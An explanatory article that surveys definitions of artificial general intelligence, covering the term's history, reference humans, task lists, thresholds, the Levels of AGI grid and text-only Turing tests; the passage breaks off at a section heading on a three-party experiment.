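# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the role of multimodal Turing tests

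## What a definition of artificial general intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that would match people at most or all mental tasks. Definitions share this idea but differ on which people the machine has to match, at which tasks, how closely and on what evidence. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, lists several definitions. One comes from a 1997 discussion of international security. OpenAI's, from 2018, is based on economically valuable work. Others consider only economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 percent.

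The same machine can qualify as AGI under one definition and fail under another, and people who argue about AGI often do not say which definition they are using. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to this omission. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, an early version of the large language models that now power chatbots, and a dispute followed. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done. They disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, which more experiments on GPT-4 would not have settled. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman both said that AGI was here, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent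 Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an unstoppable arms race. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

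Gubrud reasoned that people, more than materials or technology, limit how much a country can manufacture and how hard it can fight, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A machine that could take over from the human brain in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle would remove that limit, so he based his definition on whether a machine could replace a person in such work.

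The researchers who made the term common came to it separately, and Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he knew this title was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), an early chapter, uses both names in the forthcoming book's title, *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, and describes general intelligence as the ability to learn anything. Goertzel later organised a workshop in Bethesda in 2006 and a yearly conference that began in Memphis in 2008. In an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013),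 he says the workshop showed him how many AI researchers had such ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations.

These researchers objected to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task or a small group of tasks. Their standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing except play chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, describes the new term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that split the field into people doing meaningful work and everybody else, although the "frivolous" work on games later helped to advance machine intelligence. On either account, the term began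 as a label for a research programme, so it did not need a threshold for deciding which systems qualify.

Goertzel had considered "strong AI", the name the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred, but rejected it because philosophers already used it for a claim about minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI", doesn't suit a program that beats everyone at chess. He liked that "general intelligence" recalls the *g* factor, which many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He admitted that "general" is a problem, since no real system will ever be good at everything.

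Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, went further, telling Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines. Different problems need different abilities, and these abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, it makes little sense to treat general intelligence as something a machine either has or lacks. But we can still ask how many different things a machine can do, which is all that most definitions require.

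Breadth is also separate from skill. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general though barely articulate. On that basis, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that proposed the "Levels of AGI" scale, replies that breadth has to come with some measure of performance. A model that attempts any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong is general only in a limited sense.

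### From a concept to a test

Driving is a useful parallel. Most people agree that a competent driver is someone who can get where they need to go without endangering anyone. They can still disagree about whether a particular driver is competent, because that concept doesn't specify what to look at.

An operational definition states which observable procedure, with which result, decides whether a term applies. For example, it might define a competent driver as anyone who completes forty minutes on public roads beside an examiner without committing a serious fault. The test is the forty-minute drive. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets anyone compare many candidates. A driving benchmark might show every learner the same hundred video clips of road hazards. A score of 84 would not establish whether a learner is a competent driver without a pass mark and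 a reason to think that people who spot hazards on a screen also tend to avoid them on the road. Such a reason would support the benchmark's construct validity, which is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

Many published definitions of AGI go little further than "matches people across most cognitive tasks", and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) says that few of them have the operational content one might hope for. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, and about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. He added five tasks to test for it: understand a film, understand a novel, cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues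 welcome the list but note that, while failing some of the tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is.

One good operational definition may not end the argument over what counts as artificial general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives a reason borrowed from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who studied words that rival groups dispute indefinitely. Applying such a word to something praises it, people can weigh its several components differently, and each side knows that the others use it differently. "Intelligence" fits this description fairly well. An operational definition still helps, because people who accept the procedure no longer have to argue about the result. Any remaining dispute is about whether the procedure was the right one, which is a more substantive question.

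### The choices

Every definition of AGI needs a reference human, the person or group whose performance counts as "human-level". Legg and Goertzel's early description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, doesn't specify whether the machine must match an average person, a professional or a top performer. For its own purposes, METR uses experts as the reference and reserves the term for AI that could do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that take months.

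A definition also has to settle the range of tasks, which may be cognitive tasks in general, paid work, or a list such as Marcus's. A 2025 definition takes its list from psychology. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, to break general intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception. Murray Shanahan emphasized learning instead. In a 2015 book, he defined an AGI as a system that can *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Under this definition, a machine built with a thousand skills but unable to learn another would not qualify.

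The threshold sets how much success is enough. It covers both the level required on each task, whether equal to the reference human or better, and how to combine results across tasks. Requiring success on "most" tasks rather than "all" lets a system fail badly at a few. An average can also hide a serious weakness, since a driver who does everything well except stop would still have a high average score. This matters especially for AI systems because their abilities are very uneven, with long-term memory among the weakest in the ten-domain assessment.

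Modality means a channel of input or output, such as text, images, sound, video or physical movement. A written theory paper and a road test, for example, are clearly different kinds of driving test. Alan Turing's 1950 game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, used only written messages. Later proposals add sight, speech and physical movement.

Early visions of general AI included physical tasks. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car, and the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell told Scientific American that once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer connected to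 the internet. On her account, this happened more because of the state of robotics than because of any finding about intelligence. Morris and colleagues still defend a version of the restriction. They hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a precondition for AGI, and they allow that a machine may need a body to learn some of the cognitive tasks.

A definition should also say whether one system has to do everything. A collection of Deep Blue, a translation program, a calculator and a few thousand other specialist programs would cover a great many tasks. Few people would call it general, since it could not do a task that none of its programs covers. Current systems fall somewhere between such a collection and a single system. Musser notes that today's language models can call on other computational modules to make up for their weaknesses. People use tools too, and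 a driver who follows satellite navigation is still doing the driving, whereas one who keeps handing the wheel to a friend is sharing the task. Where AI systems fall between these two cases is a matter of judgement, and most definitions give no guidance on it.

### What a system does and how it works inside

Most current definitions of AGI are based on capability, meaning what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally. They therefore don't require consciousness (subjective awareness) or any resemblance to the brain.

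Morris and colleagues give three reasons for defining artificial general intelligence by what a machine can do rather than how it works. Scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious, so a definition that required consciousness would be impractical. Likeness to the brain seems unnecessary, because transformers, the network design behind today's language models, succeed without learning the way people do. What a machine can do is also easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for judging its effects on the world. Morris and colleagues count Gubrud's definition as partly about process because it refers to the brain's complexity and speed. That reading fits his wording but is a little unfair to Gubrud, who cared about useful work and explains in his next sentence that such systems need not follow the brain's design or be "conscious".

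Other people think that defining artificial general intelligence by performance leaves out the main thing, which is whether the machine understands. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands. He argued that the claim is false because a program could produce all the right answers without understanding any of them. For anyone who agrees, a definition based on performance can identify a useful machine but can't establish that it is intelligent. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which thinks by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which thinks as well as we do by whatever means. The term "human-level AI" tends to blur the two. The paper also distinguishes the project of building a high-performance tool from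 that of understanding and recreating the human mind. People engaged in the second project have good reason to care about a machine's internal processes as well as its performance.

Mitchell's objection is more practical. When a person passes the bar exam, we can infer that they can do much of what lawyers do, because we know roughly how people come to pass exams. A machine may have passed by reproducing its training data, in which case we can't infer the same from its score. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects to how current systems learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, and would learn and reason better than people do after reading far less.

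Some of these objections are harder for capability definitions to answer than others. Better tests can address Mitchell's, since an examiner can always change the task. Bach's can largely be restated as a capability requirement, because anyone can measure how much material a system needs before it masters something new. No performance of any kind would meet Searle's. The decision to leave consciousness out therefore rests on what people can check and what they need to know, and it does not refute someone who thinks understanding is part of the meaning of "intelligence". Even this practical case may weaken with time, as Morris and colleagues allow that research into the inner mechanisms of AI models could one day make it possible to measure how they produce their results as well.

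Sorted by these choices, five well-known definitions look like this:

| Definition | Reference human and threshold | Tasks | Modalities | One system? | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Human brain; rival or surpass | Industrial and military work that needs human intelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Mainly capability, plus brain-like complexity and speed |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Humans, unspecified; outperform | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Not stated | Capability |
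| Marcus, 2022 | Human intelligence, unspecified; comparable or better | Open-ended, with five sample tasks | Text, film and physical action | Not stated | Capability |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Skilled adults; at least the 50th percentile | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Physical action not required | Yes, each system gets its own rating | Capability |
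| Ten-domain definition, 2025, as in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | People, through adapted psychological tests; percentage score | Ten cognitive domains | Includes perception | Yes, each system gets its own score | Capability, grouped by a model of human cognition |

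## Human-level performance: which humans, which tasks, what threshold

AGI is commonly described as a machine that can do what humans can do, but no single person can do everything humans can do. Very few people can translate Portuguese, repair small engines and prove theorems, and most can do none of these well. So "what humans can do" has to mean either what some chosen person can do or what many different people can do between them.

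### Which humans

How well a machine must translate Portuguese into English to reach human level depends on which humans it is compared with. The median adult in the United States can't do it, so a machine that produces a halting, half-correct translation already does better. To match the median professional translator, the machine has to be accurate and readable nearly all the time, and to match the best, it has to produce translations of difficult poetry that other translators admire. Humanity as a whole translates among thousands of languages, which no single translator could do at any level of skill.

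The readings also differ in what a machine that met them could do. A machine that matched the median adult at everything could take on a lot of entry-level work but could not work as a surgeon. One that matched the median professional in every field could replace people in most jobs. One that matched the best expert in each field should also make discoveries that only a handful of people can make now. A machine equal to humanity as a whole would do the work of entire industries and sciences, and many people would call that superintelligence rather than AGI.

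Researchers have tried to specify the reference human more precisely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). They want the sample to reflect the range of human ability, but they require this level of education because real-world tasks often depend on knowledge gained through schooling. Morris and colleagues compare a system on each task only with adults who already have the relevant skill, such as adults who are literate and fluent in English for a test of English writing.

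The papers by Burnell and Morris both come from Google DeepMind, share three authors and use the 50th percentile as a reference point. But a percentile depends on the comparison group. A Portuguese translator that is only half correct would be above the 50th percentile of American high-school graduates and near the bottom among people who can translate.

Matching the median adult on every ability is a demanding standard for a machine. Most people would not meet it, even though it sounds like "as good as an average person". Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above their sample's median on all ten of the cognitive faculties they want to measure, which include perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Half the people in the sample are above the median on any one faculty, so if the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all of them. Mental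 abilities tend to go together, which raises the share. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets the threshold for AGI well above the abilities of the average person. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI has to "exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". The system should be able to come up with a breakthrough mathematical conjecture, not just solve one, and to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as he says Picasso and Mozart did. He also includes physical intelligence, and has elite athletes in mind. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he has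 also proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI.

Kantrowitz suggested that a system with all these abilities would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have shown that a human brain can do each of these things. He reserves "superintelligence" for feats that no brain could manage, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His answer works for each ability separately but less well for the combination, since Einstein did not compose like Mozart and neither was an elite athlete. A single system that met Hassabis's definition would be more capable than anyone who has ever lived. This may still be the right target for a field that, as he sees it, set out to reproduce everything the brain can do, but "human-level" is a slightly misleading name for it.

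The choice of standard also affects how to read Hassabis's forecasts. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that a system with all these abilities, including physical ones, was five to ten years away. A later profile, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, gives his estimate as two to three years for a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Hassabis says he keeps moving his date nearer, which may fully explain the difference. But the profile's description of AGI does not mention physical ability, so part of the difference could come from a less demanding definition.

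The comparison also depends on the tools and conditions that the person and the machine are given. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves several things unstated, including "conditions of access and effort". Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same instructions and tools, and testing each AI system whole, with whatever tools its makers have built in. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend partly on its harness, the software that supplies tools and memory, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also acknowledge that a history question no longer tests memory if the system can search the internet.

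Morris and colleagues think the right human comparison may depend on the task. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person whose car has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Under this approach, the human standard rises as people's tools improve.

### Which tasks

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues like that this definition focuses on results and can be measured in money. They object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, although they can show up indirectly in the sales of a novel or the success of a chief executive. They also think the wording implies that a system must be deployed in the economy to count as AGI, even though laws or ethical objections might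 keep a capable system from being deployed.

OpenAI's charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform, whether "work" includes manual work, or whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. Morris and colleagues infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not mean physical work, but it may have closed the division for other reasons. These gaps matter to OpenAI because the charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but did not define AGI.

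In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length. Nilsson gave a sample of 22 occupations from an American job bank, including computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper. At least eight are mainly manual, so a machine without a body could do at most 14, or 64 percent. That would meet a threshold of "most" jobs, but Nilsson's standard for human-level AI was all of them. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs, and his reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

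The fraction also depends on how one weights occupations. If every occupation has equal weight, geographers count as much as retail salespeople, although there are far more retail salespeople.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* prefers Nilsson's test to three alternatives and suggests how to run it. Testers would make a standard list of economically important jobs and give the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. MIRI concedes that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. The reference human is instead an unusually skilled person with a lifetime to train for each job. Many such people could pass nearly all the exams, and a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should train itself much faster.

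The computer scientist Ernest Davis gives a reason to distrust such exams. People design them for other people and assume that every candidate has the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner, for example, does not check whether a learner can tell a cyclist from a picture of one on the side of a van. Davis adds that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Dishwasher is on Nilsson's list, and it would be odd to count the machines that took over much of that job long ago as a step towards human-level intelligence, since they work nothing like a person at a sink.

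AI researchers have misjudged tasks in this way before. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed that there might be a trick to chess, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg, but they saw no sign of one. MIRI gives Google's driverless car as a similar example. In the 1960s such a car might have looked like proof of general intelligence, but Google's engineers made the problem easier by first mapping almost every road in the country in great detail. A machine may be able to use a simpler method for a task that requires general intelligence in a person. A job test is therefore more convincing if the jobs are varied and the developers don't know in advance which ones will come up.

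Automating a job can also lower its market value. If software learns to translate well for almost nothing, customers stop paying much for translation, and it becomes a smaller share of "economically valuable work." Nilsson partly foresaw this problem. He proposed testing whether machines *could* automate a job, whether or not anyone had done so, because many of today's jobs will disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. A fixed list of jobs and wages from a chosen year would solve the rest of the problem, much as statisticians use a fixed basket of goods to measure inflation. The list would need occasional updates, and each update could change which systems pass.

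Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test based on making money instead of a list of jobs. In his "Modern Turing Test", as Morris and colleagues describe it, an AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1,000,000. He intended it to test for "artificial capable intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out complex, multi-step tasks in the open world. Morris and colleagues think such tasks may be closer to real life than many AI benchmarks, but they find the test narrower than OpenAI's definition and worry about the risks of a system that pursues only profit.

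A system could also pass Suleyman's test by luck. A $100,000 bet at fair odds on an outcome with a one-in-ten chance will return the required $1 million one time in ten, so if developers entered 50 systems that only gambled, about five would pass. The test would need many repeated runs, or an examiner who looked at how each system made its money. It also has no clear reference human, since most people would fail it. Success depends on the competition too, because thousands of investors running the same system in the same markets could not all multiply their money by ten.

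Surveys of AI experts use a more demanding definition than OpenAI's, requiring machines to outperform people at every task instead of most. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the surveys' definition of "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Whether a machine qualifies depends on wages and computing costs as well as ability, so a machine that did everything better than people but at twice the price would not qualify. The experts' median date for such machines was 2047, with a 10 percent chance by 2027. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

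These forecasts come from work published by 2025 and are already old, but the 69-year gap between them is still informative. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what would remain of any job. The experts apparently pictured something different when asked about labour as a whole, which is a reason not to treat either date as their forecast for "AGI".

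### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues tried to bring these choices into one scheme. They begin with six principles that they think any definition of AGI should meet. It should concern capabilities rather than processes, combine generality with performance, and leave physical ability optional. The tasks it covers should include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. It should depend on a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The tasks should be "ecologically valid", meaning that they resemble things people value in real life, even if these are harder to score than a conventional benchmark. The definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by levels of automation.

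The resulting grid has performance on one axis and generality on the other. The examples come from Morris and colleagues, who call the placements approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software, compilers | People doing tasks through a crowdwork site |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
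| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Not yet achieved; would be artificial superintelligence |

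A general system is rated at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Because each task has its own comparison group, a "Competent AGI" would surpass an ordinary person by more than the name suggests. It would write as well as the median capable writer, program as well as the median programmer, and match the median of the relevant group on most other cognitive tasks.

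Morris and colleagues also use their scheme to classify rival definitions of AGI. They match Emerging AGI with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived, Competent AGI with the definitions of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman, and Exceptional AGI with OpenAI's definition. If this classification is right, some disputes about whether AGI exists are disputes about which level should be called AGI.

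Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark for their grid, and they left open which tasks to include and what proportion a system must pass. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100 percent, because people fail some tasks too. Since no list could cover everything a general system might do, they recommend a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. Testers can then show fairly easily that a system has not reached a level by finding things that people can typically do and it can't. If they search for a long time and find only very specialised failures, they can treat the rating as good enough for practical purposes. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that every task list is incomplete, although someone still has to decide when the testers have searched enough.

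The ratings of general systems date from September 2023, when Morris and colleagues rated leading language models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that depend on factual accuracy. The mathematics rating is clearly out of date. In January 2026, even while arguing that current systems were nowhere near human creativity, Hassabis took it for granted that they were solving Erdős problems, which are research questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Unskilled humans can't solve these problems, and neither can most people with a mathematics degree.

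Whether current systems have reached Competent AGI overall is harder to establish. Burnell and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's follow-up, rate no existing system. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient because there are large gaps in areas such as learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and because many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the answers. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the company considers AGI close, which implies that it has not arrived, though a 2026 comment in *Nature* argues that it has. "Emerging AGI" is best read as a rating of the chatbots of 2023. The level also runs from slightly better than a beginner to just short of the median skilled adult, so a system could improve greatly without leaving it.

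Morris and colleagues keep autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people and an AI system share the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability at which it becomes likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Revising a text with a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
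| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person calls on it | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program that analyses the games | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads; a person guides it or does parts of the task | Scientific discovery led by an AI | Expert AGI |
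| 5: Agent | The AI acts alone | A fully autonomous personal assistant, still hypothetical in 2023 | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people can choose to use less. Someone with a fully self-driving car might still drive it for pleasure or to learn. The definition in OpenAI's charter combines capability and autonomy by requiring AGI to be "highly autonomous". A system that could answer any question brilliantly but acted only on a person's instruction would not meet that definition, though it could still rank high on the grid because of its answers.

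A high rank among professionals does not guarantee that a system will be useful to them. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes a 2024 MIT study of an AI diagnostic tool that performed better than two-thirds of radiologists. That is Competent on Morris's scale, at least for that narrow task. Yet the radiologists' diagnoses became less accurate when they used the tool. The percentile measured how well the tool worked alone, not how it affected the radiologists who consulted it.

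### A worked example

The numbers in this example are all invented. Testers have compared a system with skilled adults in six domains to see whether it reaches the 50th percentile, the threshold for Competent AGI. The last two columns show what share of all wages depends on each domain, before and after cheap AI lowers the price of writing and programming.

| Domain | Percentile | Share of wages before | Share of wages after |
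|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 5% | 5% |
| Programming | 92 | 10% | 5% |
| Writing | 90 | 20% | 10% |
| Interpreting images | 55 | 15% | 15% |
| Dealing with people | 48 | 25% | 35% |
| Learning on the job | 10 | 25% | 30% |

The six percentiles average 65, so the system passes. Judged by its weakest domain, it scores 10 and fails. Weighted by the original wage shares, it scores 54.7 and passes, but with the later shares the same system scores 46.4 and fails. If the rule is to reach the threshold in most domains, it passes with four out of six, though that falls short of the "very high percentage" that Morris and colleagues have in mind.

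Percentiles are ranks, so averaging them is not strictly valid. On a bell curve, the step from the 89th to the 99th percentile is more than four times as large as the step from the 50th to the 60th. If the testers convert each rank into a distance from the median, average the distances and convert back, the unweighted result rises from 65 to about 70. None of the verdicts in this example changes, but a borderline one easily could.

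More fundamentally, the average is misleading because most jobs need several abilities at once. The invented system could finish a self-contained task superbly and still make a newcomer's mistakes in its third week, and its skill in mathematics can't make up for that. A system at the 65th percentile in all six domains would have the same score but be far more useful at work. Burnell and colleagues expect that a serious weakness in even one of their ten faculties would leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do, though they note that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to practical work. Hassabis takes a similar view in an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, asking for "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks".

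But the weakest-domain rule is harsh, since most people would fail it at the 50th percentile, just as few people are above the median in ten faculties at once. The result also depends on how finely the testers divide up the mind. If they split each of the six domains into ten parts, the lowest of the 60 scores will almost certainly be below 10, partly because of measurement error. A more sensible rule might combine a high average with a minimum for each domain, set below the median. The invented system would fail that too, unless the minimum were very low.

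Whether a real system counts as AGI also depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up under a performance-based definition but not under definitions based on psychological testing or learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the details could change if others repeated the exercise.

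Burnell and colleagues propose reporting a separate score for each faculty, with its uncertainty and no total. This preserves information that would be lost in an average. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer, for instance to settle a bet or apply a contract, would still have to choose a rule for combining the scores, preferably before seeing them.

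## The text-only Turing test as a criterion

A Turing test lets a judge make up new questions during the conversation instead of using a fixed list of tasks. The machine competes with a person, so the test also includes a human standard.

### Turing's game and his prediction

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game. A judge puts written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", whose terms he considered too unclear.

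Most later versions drop the man and woman. The judge talks to a person and a machine and has to pick the person. This changes the standard slightly. In Turing's wording, the machine has to fool the judge as often as a man pretending to be a woman would. In the modern version, it competes with a person who isn't pretending, and a judge who can't tell the two apart will be right half the time.

Turing chose written messages partly to exclude traits he considered irrelevant. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also thought that question and answer could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his short sample conversation, the judge asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and the solution to a chess problem.

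This argument works better for knowledge and reasoning than for practical skills. If a judge asks how to fillet a fish, a good answer shows that the machine can describe the job, but not that it could do it.

Turing also made a prediction that people often mistake for the rules of the test. He expected that by around 2000, computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes of questions. He did not claim that fooling the judge in 30 percent of five-minute games would show that a machine thinks, and his argument about the range of text favours a longer test, since nobody can cover many fields in five minutes. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that he set no strict threshold, although later writers often count a machine as passing if no more than about two-thirds or 70 percent of judges identify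 it.

### What makes the test easier or harder

The longest-running attempt to hold the test was the Loebner Prize, a contest that the businessman Hugh Loebner launched in 1991 and that ended in 2019. In the first contest, the organisers limited each conversation to a single topic. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which excused replies that made no sense. Some judges also mistook a human expert on Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because the expert knew so much. The contest gave an award each year to the most human-like program, but nobody ever claimed the larger prizes for a program that judges could not tell from a person.

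The number of parties in a Turing test makes a large difference. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one hidden partner and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test of this kind in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*. Judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a person in 49.7 percent of games, but they took real people for people 66 percent of the time, so GPT-4 did not reach the human level. In another two-party experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 percent of the time, a figure that also needs to be compared with the rate for real people.

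A three-party test lets the judge compare the machine with a person directly. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is human, so being too trusting or too suspicious of everybody can't cause a wrong answer. Before 2025, judges in three-party tests identified older language models as the machine more than 90 percent of the time.

The result also depends on who takes part. A bored volunteer who types one-word answers is easier for a machine to beat than someone trying hard to prove they are human. A person who shares a university or a hobby with the judge can mention things that few outsiders know. Judges in the 2023 test were more accurate if they knew more about language models or had played more games, which suggests that experts with some practice would be harder to fool. An adversarial Turing test, in which judges are told to expose the machine and choose their questions for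 that purpose, should be harder still to pass.

Researchers also disagree about how long the conversation should be. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes Turing's game as lasting as long as the judge wants, but five minutes has become the convention. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that some large online experiments restrict communication so much that a model's subtler weaknesses never show, and that a pass shows only success at a very simple version of the test, which people themselves do badly at. Forecasters use one version that lasts two hours and adds images and audio.

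The last major choice is the prompt, the written instructions the model receives before the game. Without instructions, a language model would identify itself as an AI and fail at once, so researchers have to tell it to pass as human. They can also give it a persona, a character to play.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party experiment

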